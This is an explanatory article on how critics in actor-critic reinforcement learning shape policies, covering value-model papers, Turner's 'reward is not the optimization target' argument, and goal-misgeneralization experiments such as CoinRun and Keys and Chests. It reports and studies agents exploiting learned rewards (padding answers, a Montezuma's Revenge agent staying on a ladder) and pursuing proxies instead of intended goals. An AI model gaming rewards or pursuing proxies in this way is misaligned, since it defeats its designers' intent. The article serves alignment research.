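In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), Shan, Zhong and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. Errors were about the same at every size and varied sharply between the ten repetitions at each size. The paper suggests that an ordinary critic does too little computation because it must produce its estimate in a single pass through the network. Some value functions probably need more sequential steps than one pass allows, however wide the network is.

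An alternative is a "generative critic", a language model that writes out its reasoning about a partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a stronger solver is more likely to finish the same half-finished proof. GPT-5 had much more mathematical knowledge than the policy, but without special training it predicted the policy's success poorly, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic.

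Shan and colleagues also had both kinds of critic pick the best of several possible next steps:

| Number of candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The policy improved less. With the generative critic, it averaged 51.9 across six math benchmarks, compared with 50.4 for the method of Yuan and colleagues and 50.2 for GRPO. Each round of training required about 2.1 times the resources of standard PPO.

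### Errors in a pure baseline

*Start Classifying* (2026) examines a critic at λ = 1, where the advantage is the reward minus the critic's estimate. On AIME problems from 2024, an ordinary critic overestimated the reward for answers that were likely to fail. The average advantage was −0.597 for wrong answers and +0.227 for right ones, a ratio of 2.63 in magnitude.

The proposed remedy is a categorical critic, which divides the range of possible values into 101 bins and predicts a probability for each. It learns from targets that spread some probability to neighboring bins. The actor still receives only the average of the predicted distribution. With this critic, the advantages for right and wrong answers were almost equal in size, at about 0.46. Its Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, was 19.4 percent better. The average score on five math contests rose from 15.88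 to 18.74. A critic that only predicted right or wrong averaged 15.50, so classification alone doesn't explain the gain.

At λ = 1 the critic's error cancels on average, so the lopsided advantages should not make the policy avoid failure more than it seeks success. The better critic probably helped mainly by reducing noise, although *Start Classifying* does not establish the cause.

The cancellation is exact only for a plain policy-gradient update. PPO often updates several times on the same batch and excludes tokens whose probabilities have already moved too far. With those tokens missing from the sum, a bad baseline can leave a small bias even at λ = 1.

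### Which way the average update points

Wei and colleagues made a comparison missing from these experiments, between the actor's update and the update that the reward alone would produce. Their study included more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared PPO with GRPO, using the same rule to update the actor in both, and varied the batch size, the length of the task and PPO's reliance on its critic.

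They describe each method with two numbers. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true gradient of expected reward, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The noise scale is the variance of a single-episode estimate divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine is approximately

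alignment / √(1 + noise scale / B)

A larger B shrinks the noise term, but the cosine can't rise above the alignment. Suppose a method with a critic has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, and a method without one has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. With 16 episodes per batch, their expected cosines are 0.30 and 0.13, so the critic helps. With 4,096 episodes, they are 0.79 and 0.90, because the critic's bias lowers the cosine more than its noise reduction raises it. The two methods have the same expected cosine at a batch size of 1,500.

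To measure the true gradient, Wei and colleagues ran each of a series of frozen policies for about two million episodes on the simulated pendulum and the running robot HalfCheetah. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on the pendulum. On HalfCheetah, from update 500 onward, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's in every comparison, while its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90. PPO with heavy bootstrapping lost more alignment as training went on.

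The training results mostly followed the same pattern. PPO led at the smallest batch sizes in every control setting except the shortest pendulum task. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO led in 11 of 18 comparisons and tied in four. PPO kept its lead in the other three, all on longer HalfCheetah tasks with light bootstrapping.

The effect of bootstrapping is clearest in the math results. The constant c in λ = 1 − 1/(cH) sets the weight of the actual return, which is less than 0.01 percent at the start of a long answer when c = 0.1. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

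| Answers per batch | GRPO | PPO, c = 0.1 | PPO, c = 0.5 | PPO, c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

Increasing the batch size from 64 to 4,096 answers improved GRPO by 3.2 points and the most heavily bootstrapped PPO by only 1.0. With lighter bootstrapping, PPO's final score matched GRPO's.

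On long terminal tasks, PPO, which uses a critic, outscored GRPO, which does not, by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512. At 2,048, their scores were within 0.6 points. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using about a quarter of the compute, but at 2,048 GRPO used 18 to 29 percent less compute than PPO. The value of a critic therefore depends largely on how much compute it takes to collect more attempts.

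Two further results suggest that a critic matters mainly as a baseline when there is little bootstrapping. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with c = 1.5 at every batch size. In math, a critic given the reference solution explained 97 percent of the variance in reward at the last token, compared with 53 percent for a critic without it, but the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems.

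The study's explanation is less certain for language models than for the control tasks. Wei and colleagues used gradient measurements to test their account of bias and noise only in the control tasks. In math, they measured gradients only to check the choice of group size. Their language-model training also used a different optimizer and slightly outdated samples, both of which weaken the link between alignment and progress. They used one starting model for math and one for terminal tasks, and ran the terminal training only once per setting. Their critics learned from actual returns and had access to hidden information, so critics that learn from their own predictions might be more biased.

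Alignment is nevertheless a fairly direct measure of how far a critic turns the policy away from reward. It doesn't show how the critic's errors add up over training. They might point in a different direction at each stage and largely cancel, or they might keep favoring the same behavior, as they did when answers became shorter.

### Learned evaluators without a critic

GRPO removes the critic, but the reward may still come from a learned model. If a reward model adds 0.2 to any answer that ends with a confident summary, and five of ten equally good answers end that way, those five score 0.1 above the group average and the rest 0.1 below. This error depends on what the policy wrote, so unlike a baseline it biases the policy gradient, and sampling more answers doesn't remove the bias. A rule that checks a final number avoids this problem, but it covers only tasks with checkable answers.

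Some reward models, called process reward models, also score each step of an answer. According to Yang, Jiang and colleagues, developers train some of them on human labels and others on how often sampled continuations succeed. Models trained on continuations learn essentially what a critic learns, the chance of success from a given point, but for whichever policy wrote the continuations.

Whether the policy can exploit the score then depends on how the developer uses it. Shan and colleagues argue that process reward models are easy to exploit, while a critic's estimates are safe because they serve as a baseline, though they are strictly a baseline only at λ = 1. If a process reward model gives every step its estimated chance of success as a reward, ten routine steps at 0.9 earn a total of 9, and the policy can earn more by padding its answer. If the reward is only the change in the estimate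 from one step to the next, the same ten steps earn nothing because the estimate stays at 0.9.

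## The argument that a policy inherits what its critic learned to predict

A critic's errors can push a policy in the wrong direction while training lasts. The inheritance claim goes further: a trained policy pursues what its critic learned to predict, even where this differs from what the designer meant to reward. The argument has four premises:

1. Reward enters the actor's update only through the prediction error δ.
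2. When the learner bootstraps, differences between the critic's estimates decide which actions become more likely.
3. The critic relies on whatever features predicted return in training, and some of these may be proxies, which can come apart from reward elsewhere.
4. A policy trained on this signal comes to pursue those features.

To pursue something here means to reliably choose it over the alternatives when they require different actions. A robot that pursues clean rooms picks up trash even when it gets no reward for doing so, while a robot that pursues reward leaves the trash if it can get the reward without picking it up.

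### Where the argument comes from

The alignment researcher Alex Turner, one of the two people behind ACTDE, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it but doesn't specify the network's goals. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The robot's network was processing information about trash just before the reward, so training strengthens its responses to trash. If the robot later learns that the button controls its training, it still has no particular reason to press the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. Turner expected such agents to pursue things that had accompanied reward and to care only weakly about reward itself.

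He has since qualified the argument. In November 2022 he dropped the suggestion that reward only strengthens computations a network already performs. In 2023 he added that he had analyzed only model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which don't plan with a model of the environment, although he thinks the lesson applies more widely. In 2025 he conceded that he had overlooked what pretraining does to language models. A model pretrained on text about reward may produce reward-related thoughts from the start of reinforcement learning, and training could then strengthen them. He thinks experiments should settle the question.

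Turner's argument doesn't depend on a critic. The link to critics came up in discussions of shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner then worked, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. Another summary of the theory pointed out that actor-critic training strengthens an action if it leads to a state with a higher evaluation than the one before, even if the action never helped to obtain reward. A commenter replied that this was central to their own picture, and that the distinction between steering toward reward and steering toward "subjective value-increase" lay behind their intuitions about what agents end up caring about.

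Premise 4 needs more than this intuition about training. Proponents of shard theory also hold that policy-gradient training produces actors and not graders, meaning the policy acquires tendencies to act but no internal score that it tries to maximize. Past increases in a critic's estimates could have produced all of such a policy's tendencies without making it seek further increases.

### Three gaps

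Chess can illustrate where a policy's aims could drift from the designer's. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives a reward of 1 for winning positions, −1 for losing ones and 0 for all others. A player with this reward cares about protecting the queen only as far as it helps to win.

The first gap is between the designer's intention and the reward function. If the designer wanted a patient practice partner for beginners, a reward for winning would train the policy toward a different goal.

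The second gap is between reward and true value. Losing the queen carries a reward of 0, but in most positions it greatly lowers the expected return. A correct critic therefore gives the position without the queen a lower estimate. An actor that learns from this signal to guard its queen is learning correctly, because the critic's estimates should reflect what leads to reward as well as reward itself.

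The third gap is between true value and learned value. Suppose a queen sacrifice forces checkmate a few moves later, but the critic mostly counts pieces, so its estimate drops from 0.1 to −0.7. Without discounting, δ is −0.8, and the actor becomes less likely to play the winning move. If the critic correctly valued the new position at 1, δ would be +0.9.

The inheritance claim is mainly about the third gap, the only one that involves an error by the critic. The second gap is easy to mistake for the third because in both the critic gives a high estimate to something the designer never rewarded. The second can also become the third if the rules or the opponents change after training, even if the critic stays the same.

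### When value is mistaken for reward

Adding the value of a means to the reward function, as if it were an end, can do great harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with a three-state example. The agent begins in a "common state" with a reward of 0. If it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε at each step of reaching an "instrumental goal", which has a reward of −1. There it can either stay or move to the "terminal goal", which has a large reward M. From the terminal goal it always returns to the common state. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

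With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

In a task that never ends, the value of a state is the total by which future rewards exceed the average reward. Only differences between values matter, so the table sets the common state's value to 0.

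| State | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.76 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 |

The instrumental goal is worth nearly as much as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. If a designer used these values as rewards, staying at the instrumental goal would earn 16.76 per step, while going round the full loop would earn about 2.1. The best policy under this proxy reward would therefore be to stay at the instrumental goal, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

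A proxy that mixes value with reward can fail in the same way. With these numbers, the agent prefers to stay once the proxy is about 13 percent value and 87 percent reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a share β, it is enough that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a share of 1 percent, that means ε below 1/300 and M above 90,000.

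Such mixtures can arise when a designer trains a reward model on people's choices. People tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, even if it contains no reward. The standard method assumes that they judge only the rewards inside the clip, so the reward it learns also includes how promising the final position is. If people compare single steps and judge each step by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, the learned reward equals the value function apart from a constant.

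In the 2026 version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that other researchers trained on a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To finish the level, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent went up the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and all further reward, but the agent could keep collecting the learned reward on the ladder. The example fits the two conditions they consider dangerous: the agent can't often revisit states with high reward, but it can often revisit states with high value and low reward.

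A critic inside actor-critic learning is a different case, because the actor receives the change in value and not its level. When the aim is average reward, the prediction error also subtracts the average reward r̄:

δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

With the correct values from the table as the critic, staying at the instrumental goal gives δ = −1 − 1.12 + 16.76 − 16.76 = −2.12, while moving on gives −1 − 1.12 + 18.88 − 16.76 = 0. An agent that would stay there if these values were its reward therefore learns to leave when they are its critic. Schulman and colleagues similarly note that if the shaping potential is exactly the policy's own value function, every state in the reshaped problem has a value of zero, so no state is better to be in than another.

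An error in the critic can still mislead the actor, but usually only temporarily. Suppose the critic overestimates the instrumental goal at 25 and everything else is correct. Moving on then gives δ = −8.24, which is lower than the −2.12 for staying, so a one-step actor starts to prefer staying. But with a step size of 0.1 and the other quantities fixed, each stay lowers the estimate by 0.21. After 29 stays it drops below 18.88, and moving on has the higher δ again. A fixed reward model with the same error would keep rewarding the agent for staying indefinitely.

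### Which features get the credit

The first two premises fit some algorithms much better than others. Rewards reach the actor almost directly when λ is near 1, and GRPO uses no critic. If policies trained with GRPO also pick up proxies, something other than a critic must be the cause.

Premise 3 is plausible for almost any learned predictor. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object. The critic's estimate is a weighted sum of two inputs, one for the goal and one for redness. Many pairs of weights predict the return perfectly, so which pair the critic learns depends on the learning rule. Each update changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its input, so if both weights start at zero and both inputs have a strength of 1, each weight ends at 0.5. If the input for redness is twice as strong, the weights end at 0.2 for the goal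 and 0.4 for redness, and redness accounts for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of the estimate. The critic would then give an estimate of 0.8 to a red object that isn't the goal, and only 0.2 to a goal of another color.

The same arithmetic applies to the actor. Suppose its tendency to approach an object is also a weighted sum of these two inputs. Each update multiplies δ by the strength of each input, so redness again ends up with four fifths of the influence. The split depends only on the actor's own inputs, so it would be the same whatever the critic relies on, or with no critic at all. Turner similarly argued that in a setting like this, selecting for reward during training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

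If a policy and its critic both respond to redness, that is weak evidence that one got this from the other, because they had the same experience and often have similar networks.

### Two critics, one signal

The most serious difficulty for premise 4 is that the actor receives only a number from the critic, not the features used to compute it. Suppose a green lamp hangs over the exit of the three-cell corridor, and one critic bases its estimates on the distance to the exit while another uses how bright the lamp looks. If both critics estimate the cells' values as 0.81, 0.9 and 1, every δ is the same. Two actors that started with the same weights and took the same random choices would then get identical updates and end with identical policies. If an engineer moved the lamp after training, the two critics would disagree, but the actors' policies would still be identical.

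A critic that is right on every training state therefore can't pass its proxy to the actor through δ. A proxy in the critic can affect the actor's signal only if the critic is wrong on states the learner visits, or if learning continues after conditions change.

The first way does occur, as the experiments of Yuan and colleagues showed. But their result doesn't support premise 4 in its simple form, because the critic gave higher estimates to more complete answers, yet the policy learned to write shorter ones. A policy that learns from differences between estimates doesn't necessarily end up in the states with the highest estimates.

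Errors early in training could also have lasting effects on the policy. The lamp critic might overvalue other bright places before it has learned the corridor, and the actor might learn to head for them but never return often enough to unlearn the habit.

The critic can also affect the policy without going through δ. In many designs, the actor and the critic share network layers but have separate outputs, so training the critic changes the features that the actor uses. In the example with the red goal, if the critic's updates strengthened the shared signal for redness, redness would also have more influence on the actor, even if every δ were correct. The argument about identical signals assumes separate networks, so it doesn't rule this out. Sharing layers could make the policy and the critic resemble each other, but the influence goes both ways, since the actor's updates also change the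 features that the critic uses.

### After the goal moves

The mechanism behind the inheritance claim is clearest when conditions change. For example, an agent might start in the middle cell of a corridor, with two cells on each side and an end point beyond each pair. The episode finishes when the agent reaches either end, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if a ball is there. In training, the ball is always at the right end. The policy turns right from the start cell 80 percent of the time, and after the first step it nearly always keeps going in the same direction. There is no discounting, and the critic has learned one estimate of future reward for each cell: 0.8 for the start, 1 for both cells on the right and 0 for both on the left.

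Now someone moves the ball to the left end, and the agent keeps learning with λ = 0 and a critic step size of 0.5. The table shows δ if the agent turns right in each of the next four episodes.

| Episode after the move | First step right | Second step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −0.35 | −0.375 | −0.125 |

In the first episode, the critic still reinforces the turn toward the old place, just as it did before the move. δ is negative only at the last step, where the reward fails to arrive. The critic then lowers its estimate for the last cell, which makes δ negative at the second step in episode 2, and δ becomes negative at the first step in episode 3. Over the first three episodes, the wrong turn still gets a net reinforcement of +0.1.

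If the agent turns left in the first episode, it gets −0.8 for the turn, 0 for the second step and +1 at the ball. A one-step actor therefore becomes less likely to turn left, even though the turn has just led to reward.

The outcome depends on the critic's features. A critic that had learned to predict return from the ball's position would have given the same estimates throughout training, but after the move it would value the left side at 1 and the right side at 0. If its estimate for the start cell remained 0.8, the first step to the right would get −0.8 and the first step to the left +0.2, so the actor would begin to adapt at once.

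One combination pairs a policy that follows the ball with a critic that values the ball's old location. When the ball moves, this policy mostly turns left, as the designer would want. Its first left turn receives a reinforcement of −0.8 and its second −0.4, so for two episodes the critic trains a well-behaved policy to go to the wrong place. In the third episode the turn receives +0.05, because the value of the ball's new location has spread back to the first cell on the left.

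A smaller step size or a longer corridor would prolong the effect, and a policy that stopped turning left altogether would never collect evidence that its critic is wrong. A higher λ shortens the effect. With λ = 0.95, the signal for the first wrong turn to the right is already 0.2 − 0.9025 = −0.70 in episode 1, because the negative prediction error at the end counts almost fully. If the engineer freezes the policy before the ball moves, none of this happens, and whatever the policy then does at either end comes from its own network.

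### Critics that help to choose actions

Engineers normally freeze the policy and discard the critic. According to *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), most people who train language models with PPO deploy only the policy, and often don't save or release the critic. If a policy deployed this way pursues what its critic predicted, training must have built that goal into the policy's weights.

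Liu and colleagues used the critic from the policy's training to guide text generation. For each token, their method searches through possible continuations, starting with those to which the policy assigns the highest probability. The critic scores each unfinished continuation, the search carries these scores back to the current position, and the system picks a token according to how often the search tried it. When the task was to continue a negative text in a positive tone, the search raised the success rate by 34 percentage points over ordinary sampling from the policy, and on the reverse task it raised the rate by 26 points. Using the critic to select the best of 50 finished samples brought little or no improvement, and longer PPO training also did worse than the search.

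This counts against a strong version of the inheritance argument. If the policy had fully learned its critic's standard, consulting the critic again should have changed little. Part of the gain comes from looking ahead, which the policy alone doesn't do explicitly, and PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model may also have limited what the policy learned. But in these experiments, the critic's estimates could clearly improve on the choices of the policy it had helped to train.

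Some systems use a value network whenever they act. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself. One network outputs both a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. A tree search favors moves with high probabilities that lead to positions with high estimates, while also trying moves it has rarely explored. The program then selects a move based on how often the search chose each one.

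AlphaZero has no δ. It trains its value estimates directly on the results of finished games and its move probabilities to match the search's choices. The policy therefore learns to imitate choices that the value network influenced, which is a more direct form of inheritance than anything in PPO. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) uses the same cycle with limited compute and notes that search can also override the network's initial output, for example by revealing a strong reply.

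MuZero extends this design to games whose rules the program doesn't know. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict the reward of each imagined step as well as move probabilities and values. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) notes that MuZero's search both selects actions and supplies the policy's training targets.

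People who debated Turner's argument were unsure whether MuZero's search follows predicted reward or only value. The equations of Schrittwieser and colleagues settle this. A simulation that ends l steps ahead contributes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡv

where the r's are predicted rewards and v is the value estimate at the last imagined state. On Atari games the search follows both, although with their discount factor of 0.997 the value estimate keeps 97 percent of its weight even ten steps ahead. Board games have no rewards before the end, so there the search depends on value estimates alone.

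| System | Does a critic affect choices after training? | How can reward enter those choices? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy | No | It can't, unless the policy observes it |
| PPO with the search of Liu and colleagues | Yes | As the score of a finished text, if the search reaches one |
| AlphaZero | Yes | As the result of a game, if the search reaches the end |
| MuZero on Atari | Yes | As predicted rewards |

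An error on an unfamiliar state therefore affects the two kinds of system differently. If PPO's critic would overvalue a position that never occurs in training, the error doesn't matter, because the critic never evaluates that position. If AlphaZero's value network overvalues such a position, the error can change the program's move the first time the position comes up, and once the weights are frozen, only a deeper search can correct it. Turner expects a system to optimize for reward if it searches on an explicit reward criterion, but not if it searches on a network's evaluations. The second case is a reasonable description of most AlphaZero moves, but not of those made close enough to the end of the game for the search to reach an actual win or loss.

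The trained policy still needs the value network more in some games than in others. On Atari, MuZero played well when it chose moves from the policy output alone, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. Search made a much larger difference in Go.

### Policies that learn or plan for reward

The table doesn't rule out a policy that observes reward and acts on it. Critics of Turner's argument have emphasized this possibility, because the way an algorithm trains a policy doesn't determine what kind of procedure the policy learns.

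In a task with two levers, one gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and occasionally they swap. A network without memory or inputs can only learn a fixed preference, so after a swap it keeps pulling the wrong lever until further training changes its weights. A network that receives its recent rewards as an input can learn when to switch. Each failure on the lever that used to be good multiplies the odds that a swap has happened by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the chance of a swap before any given pull is 1 percent, a swap is still slightly less likely than not after three failures in a row, and clearly more likely after four. A policy that has learned this rule changes levers after four failures in a row, even if its weights are frozen and its critic has been deleted.

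Such a policy follows reward rather than its critic's old predictions, even if an ordinary actor-critic method trained it. Premise 4 therefore does not always hold. Whether training produces a policy like this depends on whether the policy can observe reward, whether the task changes often enough to make tracking reward worthwhile, and whether the network can represent the rule.

A policy can also learn to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines DRC, an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. DRC has no built-in search procedure or model of the game. The researchers looked for planning concepts in its internal activity, traced how plans formed from them, then altered the plans and found that the agent's behavior changed accordingly. The planning resembled a search that runs forward and backward at the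 same time. It emerged during training along with the ability to benefit from extra computing time before a move.

This agent evidently has an internal standard for telling good plans from bad ones, which it applies without consulting a separate critic. That standard might match the reward, the critic's estimates, or some feature that correlated with both. In an ordinary Sokoban puzzle, plans that put the boxes on the marked squares meet all three standards, so watching the agent solve more such puzzles would not show which one it had learned.

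## Experiments on whether policies follow their critics

An agent's behavior shows which standard it has learned only when the possible standards would lead to different actions. Researchers can arrange this by training an agent where a proxy always coincides with the reward and then separating the two. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this with several games. In one, CoinRun, they also compared the policy's proxy with the critic's.

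### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade games with procedurally generated levels, which are hard to memorize. The player starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward (10). Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels so that the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the agents learned to reach the coin reliably.

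They then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agents collected the coin only somewhat more often than a policy that couldn't see it would have by accident.

Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and more randomization helped further. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of such a level gets no reward, which gives both the actor and the critic evidence against their proxies, so the improvement doesn't show which of them needed it. A similar remedy worked less well in a maze game, where a mouse had learned to go to the upper right corner because the cheese was always there. When the cheese could be anywhere in a region around that corner, the policy kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

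An agent that fails in a new level may be pursuing a different goal, or it may just be lost. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were seeking some goal and if it were following some simple rule that picks an action based on what is directly in front of it. They tried the test on a small grid, using paths they had generated. Under the test, paths to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and paths that wandered mostly at random had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. In CoinRun, the judgment that agents pursue the right-hand end rests on their behavior, and a well-trained habit of moving right would look much the same.

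### The critic's proxy and the actor's

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though the coin may have had some influence.

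Discounting explains little of the rise in value toward the end. The discount factor was 0.999, so a safe position 35 steps from the coin is worth about 3 percent less than one beside it. The critic may have learned that an agent near the end is less likely to die before reaching the coin.

It may be partly correct for the critic's estimates not to depend on the coin, because the policy it evaluates runs past coins that aren't in its way. But the critic's high estimate at the end of a level is clearly wrong when the coin isn't there.

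Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it kept moving right and went through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the policy had steered the agent toward the places the critic valued most, the agent would have stopped there or come back.

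They describe what the actor learned as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic's proxy was being at the wall, which goes along with reward only while the coin is there. The actor's proxy was moving right, which takes the agent to the wall but also past it if the agent can pass through. They add that such a mismatch between actor and critic could make an agent misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true values.

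The actor and critic may have learned different things from the same levels, where moving right, nearing the wall and nearing the coin always went together. This differs from the chain the phrase suggests, in which the critic learns from reward and the actor learns from the critic. Since a critic evaluates states and an actor chooses actions, it isn't surprising that the critic came to favor a place and the actor a direction. Training episodes also ended at the coin, so nothing had reinforced staying at the wall or returning to it.

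The CoinRun result counts strongly against the idea that a policy seeks whatever its critic rates highest. However, it can't show that the critic's proxy caused the policy to learn to move right. The critic did supply much of the training signal, since with the λ of 0.95 that Langosco and colleagues used, the full return gets only 17 percent of the weight at the first step of a 35-step level. But a critic that had learned to value the coin would have given nearly the same estimates on the training levels, and so nearly the same signal.

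### Training without the critic, or with a false one

Removing the critic is one way to test for a causal link. An agent could attempt each level several times, and the algorithm could compare each return with the average for that level, as GRPO does with answers to a prompt. If the agent still ran past coins to the end, it would not have needed a critic to learn the proxy. This result seems likely because moving right leads to the reward in every successful attempt.

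Another way is to keep the critic but deliberately add errors to its estimates in states the agent visits during training. For example, an engineer could add 1 to the estimate whenever the agent stands on a high platform, but only when computing the actor's advantages, so that the critic's own training can't remove the error. At λ = 0.95, much of this error would reach the actor, while at λ = 1 it would only act as a baseline. If agents trained at 0.95 later went out of their way to climb platforms and agents trained at 1 did not, the difference would come from the critic.

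*Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) describes CoinRun agents that used separately learned values, either in place of bootstrapped estimates or as a shaping reward. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) comes closer to the missing control, because it compares shared and separate critics for a shared actor on all 16 Procgen games, including CoinRun. But its main measure on these games is return on 200 training levels, where a policy that pursues a proxy can score as well as one that pursues the reward.

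A better measure would score policies on the proxy itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this with maze tasks where a mouse has to find cheese. After training, each policy gets a second score from a reward function that training never used. In one task, this function gives 1 point the first time the mouse reaches the corner, and in another it gives 1 point for collecting a dish. Policies that did badly on the real reward could often still earn the proxy reward. In the experiment with the false critic, a similar score could count visits to high platforms.

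### Collecting keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues also built a game in which the proxy was a means to the reward. In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using up one for each chest it opens. It earns a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed the reward.

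This habit could have begun because a critic gives credit for steps that lead to reward. Suppose each chest is worth 1, the agent opens a chest with 80 percent of the keys it picks up, and at some junction it takes a nearby key half the time. Without discounting, a correct critic assigns this key a value of 0.4 before the choice and 0.8 once the agent has it. Picking up the key therefore gives δ = +0.4, well before any chest opens, and walking past it gives δ = −0.4.

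This credit is correct in training, where keys are scarce, and the actor would receive it even without a critic. If the learner used the actual return and a baseline of 0.4, picking up the key would also give an average signal of 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, so agents could presumably learn the same habit from returns alone.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may have been easier to learn because it is less sparse than the real objective. A frequent event can speed up learning only if it brings the learner some reinforcement. In PPO, picking up a key brings reinforcement before any chest opens only if the critic's estimate rises. If their explanation is right, the critic plausibly affected how fast the agent learned to collect keys.

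To check whether the critic overvalues spare keys, one can add a key to the picture and see how the estimate changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, made edits of this kind in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. They changed one part of a PPO critic's input and kept the rest fixed. The contents of the inventory significantly influenced the estimate, and they concluded that the critic used the inventory to measure progress through the episode. More possessions need not mean a higher estimate, however, because the reward in Crafter is finite and a full inventory may mean that little of it is left to earn.

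A simpler explanation for the agents' behavior in Keys and Chests may be that they learned to respond to the look of a key. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys an agent already has, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these, even though there were still chests to open. No sensible forecast of reward would lead an agent to do this. Agents in another of the maze games also followed a visual feature. They had learned to go to a yellow diagonal line, and they chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

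### Features that pass through shared layers

In the CoinRun agents, the critic may also have influenced the actor through shared features. Both were built on top of the same network, which processed the screen, so training the critic also changed the features available to the actor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the critic's training dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy.

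Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, tried to keep the benefits of shared features while reducing the interference. Their method, PPG, uses separate networks for the policy and the critic and alternates between two phases. In the first phase, PPO trains both networks. In the second, the policy network also learns to predict value, using an extra output that has no other purpose. It minimizes

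½(V_policy(s) − target)² + β × KL(old policy, new policy)

where the KL term penalizes changes in the action probabilities. The second phase thus changes the features beneath the policy while mostly preserving its current choices, and later policy updates build on the new features. The critic's task can therefore affect what a policy will learn without much immediate change in its behavior.

PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. Extra training in the second phase generally helped, up to about six passes over the data, but running this phase too often hurt performance. Cobbe and colleagues think that in these games the shared features helped more than the critic's improved accuracy.

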